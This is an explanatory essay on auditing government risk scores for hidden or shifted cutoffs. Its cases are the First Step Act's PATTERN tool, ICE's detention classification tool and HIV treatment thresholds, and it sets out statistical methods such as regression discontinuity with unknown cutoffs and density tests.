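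The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) set that cutoff at 21 for men on the violent scale. In spring 2020, because of COVID-19, Attorney General William Barr told prisons to give priority for home confinement to prisoners who posed minimal risk. Blayne Davis, serving a fraud sentence in Louisiana, had a violent score of 7 and expected to qualify, but ProPublica reported that prison staff told him he was in the low category. When he pointed to the published chart, someone handed him a different one, printed from the Bureau of Prisons' intranet, on which minimum risk ended at 6.

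The new chart came from an unpublished draft policy. A spokesman confirmed that the bureau had revised the categories without informing the public. He defended the change by saying that the 2019 report was interim and included notice that updates would follow. Still, the law required the department to publish its method, and the cutoff of 6 remained hidden until at least late May 2020.

A single prisoner's score and risk level were enough to contradict the published cutoff, but without the second chart the case would have been weak. Staff were working out the levels by hand, and Davis's could easily have been a mistake. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that when researchers recomputed the levels of everyone in custody in November 2020, more than 20% differed from what staff had recorded.

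Other evidence available at the time would have been less useful. Staff entered only the final risk level in the computer and left the scores on paper, so the digital records could not be used to put bounds on a cutoff. The totals were also ambiguous. By 21 May the bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision, while roughly 20% were at minimum risk under the 2019 rules. A stricter cutoff could explain some of that gap, but minimum risk had never guaranteed release.

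### Did the points change as well?

A point meant different things on the two charts, so the fall from 21 to 6 was not a tightening of 15 points. The bureau began scoring prisoners with a revised tool, version 1.2, in late January 2020. Davis received his 7 in April, so the 2019 chart was for a different scale from the one used to score him.

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the points for version 1.2. On the men's violent scale, version 1.2 raised the maximum for criminal history from 10 to 20 and the maximum for age from 15 to 20. A man of 38, like Davis, got 12 points for his age instead of 9. The revision also removed an item for age at first conviction, which had been worth up to 6 points. Without the rest of his file, nobody can say what Davis would have scored on the old scale.

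The share of prisoners in a band and their rearrest rate don't depend on the scale, so they allow a fairer comparison. In the department's 2019 figures, 49% of released prisoners were at minimum risk on the violent scale, and police later rearrested 4% of that group for violence. Under version 1.2, the band held 20% of prisoners, and police rearrested 1% of them. The two sets of figures cover different release years, but that can't plausibly explain such a large drop, so the cutoff for minimum risk on the violent scale must have become much stricter.

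Between the two versions, the distribution of people across the risk levels stayed roughly the same on the general scale, where the share in the minimum band fell from 20% to 17%, but it changed on the violent scale. The National Institute of Justice later wrote that the distribution appeared to have stayed the same, which is wrong for the violent scale.

The effect on prisoners' final levels was smaller than the effect on the violent scale alone, because prisoners had to be at minimum risk on both scales. In the 2019 figures, 20% of people were at minimum risk on the general scale and 20% were at minimum risk overall, so the violent cutoff excluded almost nobody who had passed the general one. By contrast, the National Institute of Justice's tables for November 2020 imply that 22,480 men in custody were at minimum risk on the general scale, and that 3,950 of them, nearly 18%, missed the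 overall minimum level because of their violent score. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies these tools, told ProPublica that changing the cut points effectively changes the instrument.

### Where the cutoffs stand now

The table gives the highest score that counts as minimum risk for men, and the share of all released prisoners, men and women, in the minimum band of the violent scale.

| Version | Violent scale, men | General scale, men | Share at violent minimum |
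|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 report | 21 | 10 | 49% |
| 1.2, in use from January 2020 | 6 | 8 (first printed as 10) | 20% |
| 1.3, as set out in December 2021 | 7 | 11 | 20% |
| 1.3, in force since May 2022 | 7 | 5 | 20% |

The cutoff first printed as 10 is a different kind of discrepancy. The developers' analysis of version 1.2 used a general cutoff of 8 for men, but a department report and the bureau's scoring sheets gave it as 10. An auditor who compared the bureau's practice with the published chart would have found that they matched and missed that both departed from the developers' analysis. The bureau corrected the cutoff along with three errors in the points, and committed to reassessing 1,745 prisoners whose risk level was affected.

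Reviewers had also found mistakes in the data behind the weights, which led to version 1.3. They set its cutoffs to match, as closely as possible, the share of people and the reoffending rate at each level of version 1.2. That moved the men's cutoff on the violent scale from 6 to 7. A man with a 7 now counts as minimum risk on that scale, but Davis would not necessarily qualify, because the points had changed again. The maximum for a history of violence went from 7 to 14.

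Choosing a cutoff to match a share of the population resembles a quota rule, but the bureau then kept the cutoff fixed. When the National Institute of Justice applied version 1.3 to men released in later years, 16.4% to 17.2% were classified as minimum risk on the violent scale at their last assessment, compared with 15% in the data used to set the cutoff. Under a true quota, the cutoff would have moved to keep the share at 15%.

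The next change was public. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) says that in April 2022 the Attorney General changed the general cutoffs to reduce racial disparities and let more people earn extra time credits towards early release. For men, the top of the low band rose from 32 to 39, while the top of the minimum band fell from 11 to 5. The institute's summary of the change doesn't discuss the second shift. Time credits depend on being at low risk or better, so the stricter minimum cutoff doesn't affect them. That cutoff could matter a great deal under another policy like Barr's, which gave priority to the minimum group.

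The Bureau of Prisons lists these cutoffs in *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*. A scoring sheet from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, dates them to 7 May 2022. Version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Women and men have separate scales, and the minimum band on the violent scale ends at 1 for women and 7 for men. The scales also assign points differently, so the lower cutoff does not by itself show a harsher standard for women. In the data used to build version 1.3, the minimum band contained 48% of women and 15% of men, and about 2% of each of these groups were later rearrested for violence.

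## Locating a cutoff in records of scores and actions

When staff override the system, an agency can leave alone someone who scored higher than someone it acted on. The highest scorer it left alone and the lowest scorer it acted on then no longer bracket the cutoff. But the auditor can still calculate the share of people the agency acted on at each score and look for a score where that share jumps. Like the bracket, this works for every kind of score.

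### The size of the jump

Let p(s) be the chance that the agency acts on a person with score s. There is a fuzzy cutoff at t if p(s) jumps there by an amount j between 0 and 1, where

j = (limit of p(s) as s approaches t from above) − (limit of p(s) as s approaches t from below).

If j = 1, the cutoff is strict. When scores are whole numbers, nobody's score is arbitrarily close to t, so the auditor has to extend the trend from below t and compare it with the actual rate at t.

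Suppose officers at the invented agency act on 20% of people who score just below 70, mostly because of tips, and on 40% of people who score 70 or just above. Then j is 0.2. If scoring 70 or above never protects anyone from action, about 20% of people near the cutoff would face action on either side of it, 60% would not face action on either side, and the remaining 20% would face action only if they scored 70 or above.

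Researchers in economics and medicine use such jumps in "regression discontinuity" studies, which compare people just above and just below a cutoff to learn what a treatment does. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, call j the take-up effect and treat it as a measure of how closely actual care follows the rule. Their method requires a known cutoff, whereas an auditor must find the cutoff and may not need to know the effect of the action.

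### How many people the search needs

An auditor who already suspects a particular cutoff can compare the people just below it with the people just above. If the two rates of action are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of people needed on each side is about

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z_α is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20% and 40%, the numerator is (1.27 + 0.53)², or about 3.25, and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 81.

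An auditor who has no particular cutoff in mind has to test every score. Testing 100 candidate cutoffs at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if the agency had no cutoff. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each candidate is tested at the 0.05% level. That raises z_α to 3.48 and n to about 194. The correction is stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring candidates share many of the same people and their false alarms tend to occur together.

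The number of people an auditor needs depends more on the size of the jump in the action rate at the cutoff than on the number of candidate cutoffs. If the rate rises only from 20% to 30%, the auditor needs about 293 people on each side to test one candidate and about 700 on each side to test 100.

In a random sample of 1,000 of the invented agency's files, only about 11 people would score 70 or more, so the auditor would have almost no chance of finding the jump. In the full March file, about 93 people score exactly 70, which is enough to test that one candidate. To search through 100 candidates, the auditor would also have to include people who score 71 and 72. But if the rate of action climbs with the score anyway, two wide groups will differ even if there is no cutoff between them. Adding more months of data helps less than it seems to, because many of the same people come back with the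 same score.

### Weighing one cutoff against another

Only the records of people who scored exactly 70 can show whether the cutoff is 70 or 71, because everyone else falls on the same side of both. A score of 69 or below is under both cutoffs, and a score of 71 or above meets both.

If the agency acted on 37 of those 93 people, and the rates are known to be 20% below the cutoff and 40% above it, the auditor can compare how well the two cutoffs predict that result. The ratio is

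(0.4/0.2)³⁷ × (0.6/0.8)⁵⁶ ≈ 14,000.

Under Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the two cutoffs beforehand. Even an auditor who had thought 71 a hundred times more likely than 70 would now favour 70 by about 140 to 1. If the file held only nine people with a score of 70, and the agency had acted on four of them, the ratio would be about 4, and the auditor's earlier opinion would still matter a lot.

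In practice nobody hands the auditor the two rates, and they may vary with the score. Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, deal with this by estimating the cutoff and the whole action curve together. They call their method LoTTA, short for Local Trimmed Taylor Approximation. For an audit, it would go like this:

1. Assume that the chance of action never falls as the score rises. On each side of the cutoff, model the chance as two connected straight lines, neither of which slopes downward. This keeps the curve from bending to fit every accident in the data.
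2. Set a minimum size for the jump, by default 0.2. Without a minimum, a very steep slope could pass for a jump, and the cutoff would have no definite location.
3. Choose a prior, which is the probability given to each possible cutoff before looking at the data. The simplest prior treats every score in a plausible range as equally likely.
4. Use a computer to draw thousands of combinations of cutoff and curve, each in proportion to how well it fits both the prior and the data. The share of draws with a given cutoff is that cutoff's posterior probability.

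The full model also uses outcomes. If the action changes what happens to people afterwards, the outcomes should jump at the same score as the actions, which helps locate the cutoff. Kowalska and her co-authors recommend fitting the actions alone first and then checking that the full model gives the same cutoff.

The assumption in step 1 can fail in a security setting. If the highest scorers are already in detention, officers have no reason to visit them, and the rate of visits will fall at the top of the scale. The auditor should exclude people in detention before fitting the curve.

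### The HIV clinics that used 355

The method's most useful result for auditors comes from a South African HIV programme. National guidelines recommended immediate antiretroviral therapy for patients with fewer than 350 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per microlitre of blood. Kowalska and colleagues used the CD4 count as the score and counted deferring therapy as the action, so that the action would become more likely as the score rose. They gave every cutoff from 300 to 400 the same prior probability.

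The most probable cutoff was 355, with a 95% interval from 354 to 358, which excludes the guideline's 350. Doctors seem to have treated patients with counts of 350 to 354 as if they also qualified for immediate therapy.

The table compares this result with that of local linear regression, the standard method, which fits a line on each side of a cutoff the researcher supplies. Estimated jumps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

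| CD4 counts included | Patients | Standard method at 350 | Standard method at 355 | LoTTA, cutoff at 355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 950 | 6,819 | 19 (11 to 28) | 26 (17 to 34) | 28 (20 to 33) |
| 200 to 500 | 3,507 | 9 (−5 to 22) | 19 (5 to 33) | 27 (20 to 32) |

An auditor who tested only the official cutoff in the larger data set would have found a clear jump at 350 and concluded that the clinics followed the guideline. The real jump was so close to 350 that it showed up in that test. Earlier researchers had analysed the same data by accepted methods without noticing the discrepancy. An auditor who finds a jump at the stated cutoff therefore still needs to check whether neighbouring scores fit better.

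Both LoTTA intervals start at 20, the minimum the researchers had imposed. The standard method, which has no such minimum, also estimates a jump at 355 that is clearly above zero. The evidence for the shifted cutoff is good, but nobody knows why it shifted. Rounding or a garbled instruction could have caused it, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding the real cutoff.

In simulations with 500 people and a jump of 55 percentage points, the estimated cutoff was typically off by the equivalent of half a point to two points on a scale of 0 to 100. When the jump was 30 percentage points and outcomes didn't change at the cutoff, the typical error was more than five points. Auditors of threat scores will often have no help from outcomes either, since they may have no outcome data. The computation is also slow. The larger HIV data set took 13 hours on a laptop-class processor, so an auditor with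 100,000 files would do better to analyze only those near the plausible cutoffs.

### Break points and automated searches

Economists had older ways to look for an unknown cutoff. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, tries each candidate in turn, fits one model to the people below it and another to the people above, and adds up the squared errors. Call the total S(t). The estimate is the candidate t̂ with the smallest total. To get a 95% confidence region, he keeps every candidate for which

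n × (S(t) − S(t̂)) / S(t̂) ≤ 7.35,

where n is now the number of people in the whole data set.

At the invented agency, moving the cutoff from 70 to 71 puts 93 people on the wrong side, and the predicted rate for them is off by 0.2. This adds about 93 × 0.2², or 3.7, to the sum of squared errors. The average squared error per person near the cutoff is about 0.2, so the left-hand side is about 19, and the auditor can exclude 71. If only nine people had that score, the left-hand side would be about 2, and 71 would stay in the region. As in the Bayesian calculation, the estimate is most precise when the jump is large and many people score near it.

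Hansen assumes that the scatter of the data doesn't change abruptly at the cutoff. For yes-or-no actions it does, because the variance is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.16 to 0.24 when the rate of action p jumps from 20% to 40%. The figure of 7.35 is therefore only a rough guide for audits. An auditor can check it by simulating agencies with a known cutoff and counting how often the region contains that cutoff.

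Porter and Yu (2015), in *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points*, estimate the jump at every candidate cutoff and pick the score where the squared jump is largest. For a fuzzy cutoff, they add the squared jump in outcomes to the squared jump in actions. They then treat the cutoff as known when estimating the treatment's effect, and prove that this does not make the estimate less accurate in very large samples. This suits their goal of estimating the effect, but an auditor reports the cutoff itself and should include an uncertainty range for it, as Hansen's method and LoTTA do.

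The suggested search range, from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the data, would also be a bad choice for a threat score. At the invented agency, 98.9% of people score below 70, so the search would stop well below the cutoff.

All of these methods require the auditor to know which score to examine, but agencies often hold several, and a rule may also depend on age or district. In 2018 William Herlands and colleagues published an automated search for cutoffs when the relevant variables are unknown. It first models the chance of treatment as a smooth function of all the recorded variables, then searches small groups of similar people for a dividing line across which treatment changes more abruptly than the model predicts. If an agency adds two scores together before applying a cutoff, the auditor could also use the method in *A Smoothed Least Squares Estimator For Threshold Regression Models*,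 which extends Hansen's approach to a threshold on a weighted combination of variables.

A wider search raises the risk of false alarms, but correcting for this takes relatively little extra data. With 50 variables and 100 candidate cutoffs for each, a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 tests raises the number of people needed on each side of a cutoff from 194 to about 288. Interpreting the results is harder. A jump at age 18 may only mean that the law treats minors differently, and the auditor has to read the rules to rule out such explanations.

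### Curves that hide a cutoff or imitate one

A steep curve can look like a jump. Kowalska and colleagues tried LoTTA on 1,923 cancer patients, for whom a common guideline recommended chemotherapy at an "oncoscore" of 26 or more. Use of chemotherapy rose quickly between 20 and 30. The posterior for the cutoff was split between 25 and 26, and the estimated size of the jump piled up near the minimum, which was set at 20 percentage points. When the researchers lowered the minimum to 10, the estimate peaked at about 19 but still partly piled up near the new minimum. They concluded that the curve was probably steep but continuous. Because the method always returns a jump at least as large as the minimum, an auditor who reports only the most probable cutoff, without checking for this pile-up, could wrongly report a threshold at an agency where officers just get more worried as the score rises.

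Coarse scores make it harder to tell a cutoff from a smooth curve. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rate of action might be 22% at six and 45% at seven, and either a cutoff or a smooth curve could produce those rates. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains that methods that assume a continuous score need changes when many people share the same value. Data on more people at six and seven would help estimate the two rates more precisely but wouldn't show how the rate changes between those scores. The raw score from which the agency computed the scale, if one exists, would help far more.

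Pooling records across districts can hide cutoffs. Suppose a city has 20 districts of equal size, each with a different cutoff, one at every score from 65 to 84. If the rate of action in each district jumps from 20% to 40% at its cutoff, the citywide rate rises by only one percentage point at each of those scores, and the plot shows a gentle slope.

Medical cutoffs can differ between hospitals. Typical guidance recommended a lung scan for patients whose D-dimer blood test was above 500 nanograms per millilitre, but Cattaneo and Titiunik mention that some hospitals used 460 or 470. Each Dutch hospital can choose the patient age at which it switches to a different way of attaching an artificial joint, and researchers who wanted to study those cutoffs couldn't get data that identified the hospitals. An auditor should therefore ask which office or district handled each case, even if a code replaces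 its name. If that isn't available, the auditor can use a search described by Porter and Yu, which finds the largest jump, sets aside the scores around it and looks for the next. It can separate two or three widely spaced cutoffs, but not the 20 in the example.

Offices with the same cutoff can also differ in how often they follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero et al., 2026) cites a study of a Kentucky bail reform in which judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Plotting each group separately would show such a difference, which a single plot would hide by averaging the groups together.

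### Staff who edit scores near the line

Officers who know the cutoff may change what they enter. An officer who wants to visit someone with a score of 69 might add a doubtful gang affiliation to the file to raise the score to 70.

Raising people's scores to the cutoff distorts the rate of action on both sides of it. Suppose an agency would ordinarily act on 20 of the 100 people who score 69 (20%) and 37 of the 93 who score 70 (40%). Staff then move 15 of the 20 people it would have acted on at 69 up to 70. The agency now acts on five of the 85 people left at 69 (6%) and 52 of the 108 at 70 (48%). The apparent jump is 42 percentage points, about twice the real jump of 20.

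The economist Justin McCrary's density test, published in 2008, checks for such editing using counts of people instead of actions. If nobody interferes, the number of people should change gradually from one score to the next. Here, 85 people have a score of 69 and 108 have a score of 70, whereas without the editing the counts would have been 100 and 93. McCrary's test requires a known cutoff, but Porter and Yu extend their own test to unknown cutoffs by dividing the scores into narrow intervals and searching the counts for a break.

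The density test is one of the few ways an auditor can learn about a cutoff from scores alone. Staff who can see the threshold may alter the inputs to suit it, which can make scores pile up around that value. If scores pile up at 70, the auditor has good reason to request the action records for people near 70.

A pile-up of scores at or just above 70 is weaker evidence of a cutoff than a jump in actions. A points scale can produce a pile-up without any editing if a common item is worth many points, so the auditor should compare the counts with those from a period or an office where 70 had no consequences. The test can also miss edited scores. If officers raise 15 people's scores above the cutoff and lower 15 others' below it to spare them, the counts don't change.

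### Randomising which score officers see

A rate of action that rises with the score doesn't prove that anyone used the score. Officers' decisions and the model's scores may agree because both are based on the same file. A sudden jump at a score of 70 is harder to explain that way, since nothing about the people themselves should change abruptly there. But the jump might come from another rule with the same cutoff, such as one that assigns everyone at 70 or above to a more aggressive unit.

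Randomly changing the displayed score is the cleanest way to test whether it affects decisions. For the 2022 admissions round of a selective American university, Lee and colleagues trained two machine-learning models to predict admission, using the same method but slightly different years of past data. Both models scored all 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 14,305 applicants.

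Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. But among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who had only plotted admissions against scores would have thought the score had a much larger effect.

The higher score might still have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter, because the 95% interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points and only about 4% of these applicants got in when admissions officers saw the lower score. The estimated effect may have been small because officers ignored the score, or because they relied on it but disregarded small differences. The university also didn't apply a cutoff to the score at any stage, so the experiment provides little evidence about how police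 officers would respond to a cutoff at 70.

However, the design could be adapted to look for a cutoff. The auditor would select people whose two scores fall on either side of a candidate cutoff, such as 68 and 73 for a cutoff of 70. If officers act at 70, showing them the 73 should raise the rate of action, while for someone with scores of 61 and 66 the choice should make little difference. Comparing pairs across the scale could show where the displayed score begins to affect officers' actions. To detect a rise in the rate of action from 20% to 40% at one candidate cutoff, the auditor would have to show officers the lower score for about 81 people and the higher score for another 81.

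An outsider cannot run this experiment without the operator's cooperation. Lee and colleagues argued that neither model was known to be worse, so no applicant received a score that the university had reason to distrust. They still accept that the less favourable score had real consequences for the applicants who drew it. An agency might reasonably run the same experiment on offers of social services, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for detention or a strike.

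## Threshold changes over time and repeated scoring

An agency can move its cutoff at any time, including after an auditor has located it. To detect a move, the auditor can track how often the agency acts on people with a given score each month. Suppose the agency acts on 20% of the people who score in the 70s each month through May, then on 40% in June. The score range is the same, so something else must have changed around the start of June.

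Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 20-point rise, because with 929 people in that range each month, the standard error of the difference between two months is about 2 percentage points. The auditor can date the change by searching over dates in the same way as over scores. Daily records help a lot. If the agency changed its setting on 16 June, monthly records would show 20% in May, about 30% in June and 40% in July, which looks more like a gradual drift than a switch.

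### Ruling out other causes

The number of actions can rise simply because more people have high scores. Let N(s) be the number of people with score s in a month, and p(s) the share of them on whom the agency acts. If 1 marks the earlier month and 2 the later one, the change in the total is

Σ [N₂(s) − N₁(s)] × p₁(s) + Σ N₂(s) × [p₂(s) − p₁(s)].

The first sum is the effect of having more or fewer people at each score, and the second is the effect of changing how the agency treats people at a given score. Say the agency follows its cutoff strictly and takes 160 actions in May, all on people who score 80 or above. In June it acts on 200 people who score 80 or above and 1,000 who score in the 70s, for a total of 1,200. Of the 1,040 extra actions, 40 come from the larger number of people at 80 or above, and 1,000 come from acting on people in the 70s, whom the agency left alone in May.

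This doesn't completely rule out a changed population. If police start arresting a different kind of person in June, people who score 73 may look more dangerous to officers in ways the score doesn't capture. With persistent scores, the auditor can avoid this problem by looking only at people who were on file in both months with the same score and no new entries.

A new version of the model is more troublesome, because it can look like a moved threshold or hide one. If a vendor's update takes ten points off every score and the agency lowers its cutoff from 80 to 70 to compensate, the agency acts on the same people as before, but the rate of action at a score of 73 goes from zero to 100%. If the update adds ten points and the cutoff stays at 80, the rate at every score stays the same, but the agency now also acts on people who used to score in the 70s. The auditor should therefore run the same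 set of old files through both versions. An auditor without access to the model can make a rougher check by looking for many scores that jumped on the same day without any change in the underlying files.

Staff may also have become harsher without any change to the system. Moving the cutoff from 80 to 70 affects only people who score in the 70s, whereas officers who are more worried in general will probably also act on more people in the 50s and 60s, and some offices will shift before others. But a memo telling everyone to act at 70 would look as abrupt as a new software setting, so the auditor needs the recommendations that officers saw. A different recommendation at a score of 73 means the system changed, whereas a change only in officers' actions means the staff did.

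### A detention tool in 19 versions

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants, has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whom to detain. The tool is rule-based and adds up points for factors such as convictions, suspected gang ties and family in the country, using tables that officials can edit. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool from internal records. They asked for the evidence behind the points but received no document explaining where the points came from.

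The tool produces one score for danger to the public and another for risk of flight, and sorts each into low, medium or high. A grid gives a recommendation for each of the nine combinations. At first, the four possible recommendations were to release, to detain with the option of release on bond (a cash deposit), to detain without bond, or to leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to give a reason for departing from the tool's recommendation.

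Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Not all of the versions mattered much, since some belonged to the pilot and three came out on consecutive days in January 2014. Evans and Koulish identify two major revisions in those years.

| Rules in force | Low danger score | Low flight score | Medium on both | High on both |
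|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2014 | 0 to 4 | −5 or less | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 0 to 3 | −2 or less | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| From February 2015 | 0 to 3 | 1 or less | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

Under the original rules, someone with two minor traffic offences in the past five years had 4 danger points, which counted as low danger. In January 2014 the maximum for low danger fell to 3, so the same 4 points became medium and ruled out a recommendation of release. In February 2015 the threshold stayed at 3, but ICE cut such offences to zero points, so the person was low again.

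The two kinds of change can also combine to raise a person's rating. In January 2014 a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana went from 2 points to 4. A person with no other record would have been rated low with 4 points under the old band or 2 points under the new one, but was rated medium with 4 points under the new one. An auditor who tested each change on its own would conclude that neither affected this person.

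The cutoff for low flight risk rose from −5 to 1, which by itself would have made scoring more lenient, but the points also changed. From February 2015, anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 got 14 points for that alone. Community ties could take off at most six, so such a person couldn't score below 8 and couldn't be rated low risk. Evans and Koulish trace the 2014 date to the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, which targeted recent arrivals, and argue that it doesn't measure whether someone will abscond.

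The February 2015 version also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined decisions by ICE's New York office about people it could legally release. The office set a bond in 14% of these cases in 2014 and for one person in 2016.

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the release recommendation as well, so the tool could no longer recommend release at any score. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that the new version referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

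Outsiders learned the cutoffs only through records requests. Evans, Koulish and three colleagues filed five requests in autumn 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no records of the scoring method. After appeals and a lawsuit, it agreed to release the scoring tables with their changes over time, internal memos, training material and the outcomes of 1.4 million assessments. The New York data came from a separate request by the New York Civil Liberties Union. The requests were too slow to reveal the 2017 change as it happened. Reuters reported it a year later, in June 2018.

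### When staff move before the threshold

In February 2013, just after the national launch, supervisors were overriding the tool's recommendation 25% of the time. ICE treated this as a fault in the tool. In a memo on the January 2014 revision, it told field offices that the new scoring would better match the decisions staff were already making, and that supervisors would need to override it less often. Evans and Koulish found that the revision followed supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, rather than evidence that people the tool had rated low-risk were committing new crimes.

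Here staff were using the threshold before it was written down. An official change of threshold may therefore produce no jump in detentions if staff have already been applying the new one for months. An auditor who found no jump would be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed, or that the threshold had no influence on later decisions.

Koulish and Calvo observed staff behaviour change while the tool stayed the same. Under one version, officers' rate of disagreement with the recommendation fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Before the 2016 election it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. Koulish and Calvo attribute much of this to politics, since the officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump. Holding the version constant rules out a change in the tool but not in the caseload, which also affected how often officers disagreed. Officers also disagreed more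 on Thursdays and less on Fridays, so an auditor working with daily records should compare the same days of the week.

In February 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans found that in New York, overrides for people at low risk to public safety rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, when the new version of the tool stopped recommending release.

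The override rate can fall because the tool's recommendations changed, even if officers' decisions did not, so the drop does not by itself show a return to the old practice. Suppose officers detain everyone and the tool recommends release in 15% of cases, making the override rate 15%. If the tool then recommends detention for everyone, the override rate falls to zero, although officers are detaining the same people. An auditor needs the final decisions as well as the overrides, and should compare override rates only between periods with the same recommendation rules.

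### Two measures of the 2017 change

Hausman estimated the effect of the June 2017 version with a "regression discontinuity in time", which tests for a jump in outcomes at a known date instead of at a known score. The share of all decisions that ended in release, outright or on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. A slow trend in arrests or attitudes can't explain a sudden fall on that date, but a method based on dates alone can't separate the effect of the new version from that of any separate order given to staff on the same day.

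Hausman's figures on overrides strengthen the case that the software was the cause. Before the software changed, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Afterwards they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though there were many more of them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The new version changed the flight-risk scores along with the recommendations, and Hausman couldn't separate their effects.

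The cut in supervisor referrals may also have reduced releases. In the first month after the national launch, the tool recommended release in only 0.8% of cases, yet supervisors released 10% of people. At least 9% of people were therefore released without a recommendation of release. If most releases still happened this way in 2017, cutting referrals by two-thirds could have prevented more releases than removing a recommendation that officers mostly ignored.

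The New York figures look far more dramatic. Among people at low risk on both scales, ICE released 50% to 70% under the versions in use up to February 2015, 30% to 40% later that year, and under 5% under the Trump-era versions. There are several reasons why this fall is so much larger than Hausman's:

- Hausman counts all decisions, including those about people whom ICE would have detained under either version. In the national data for 2012 to 2016 that Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, cleaned and analysed, 18% of detain-or-release decisions concerned people whom the law required ICE to detain because of the charges against them. The New York figure covers only the people with most to lose.
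- The New York comparison spans several years, two revisions of the tool and a change of enforcement policy. Hausman's is between the periods just before and just after one date, by which time New York officers were already overriding many more recommendations.
- Hausman includes release on bond, while the New York figures count release without it.
- New York is one field office, and ICE let its offices keep their own policies on bond and detention.

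The difference in who is counted could alone produce most of the gap. Suppose 10% of all decisions concern people at low risk on both scales, and the release rate for that group falls from 50% to 5% while the rate for everyone else stays the same. The overall release rate then falls by only 4.5 percentage points, close to Hausman's result.

Hausman's estimate is the better guide to the effect of the June 2017 version. The New York series is better evidence of how far treatment of low-risk people changed over the whole period, but it can't be used to attribute that change to a single cause. In the same series, the share of people detained without bond who were at low risk to public safety rose from 14% in 2016 to 29% in 2017, but this could happen simply because ICE arrested more low-risk people. The table behind those shares also adds up to 38,324 detentions, more than the 33,413 cases in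 the data set.

### A fresh chance of error every month

ICE runs its tool when it takes someone into custody, but an agency with persistent scores may score the same person every month for years. Each new score is another chance for a harmless person to score above the threshold.

Suppose that 0.5% of harmless people score above the threshold in any month, and that each month is independent. A harmless person then has about a 74% chance (0.995^60) of staying below the threshold for five years, and about a 26% chance of crossing it at least once. At this error rate, about 500 of the invented agency's 99,900 harmless people would score above the threshold in any given month, and about 25,900 would do so at some point in the five years.

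Small differences in the monthly rate add up in the same way. At the agency's stated cutoff of 80, about 0.1% of harmless people score above it each month, and 6% would do so at least once over five years. At its actual cutoff of 70, the monthly rate is 1% and the five-year figure would be 45%.

Most threat scores, however, are not independent from one month to the next. Much of a person's file, such as an old conviction, stays the same, so someone who is wrongly above the threshold in March will probably still be above it in April. In Chicago, nobody updated the scores for more than two years, so during that time they were perfectly correlated between months.

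A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a harmless person above the line is still above it next month. To keep 0.5% above the line in every month, the chance that someone below it crosses must be

a = 0.005 × (1 − q) / 0.995,

and the share of people who are above it at least once in 60 months is

1 − 0.995 × (1 − a)⁵⁹.

| Chance of still being above the line next month | Share ever above it in five years | Harmless people affected | Average months above it, per person affected |
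|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent months) | 26% | 25,900 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 14% | 14,200 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 3,400 | 8.8 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 790 | 38 |
| 100% (scores never change) | 0.5% | 500 | 60 |

Correlated errors concentrate the time that harmless people spend above the threshold on fewer of them, without reducing the total. Whether that is worse than independent errors depends on the action. If exceeding the threshold once can lead to a raid or a strike, independent errors are much more dangerous because more people exceed it at least once. If the action is extra checks at every border crossing, it may be worse for 500 people to face them for five years than for 25,900 people to face them for about a month.

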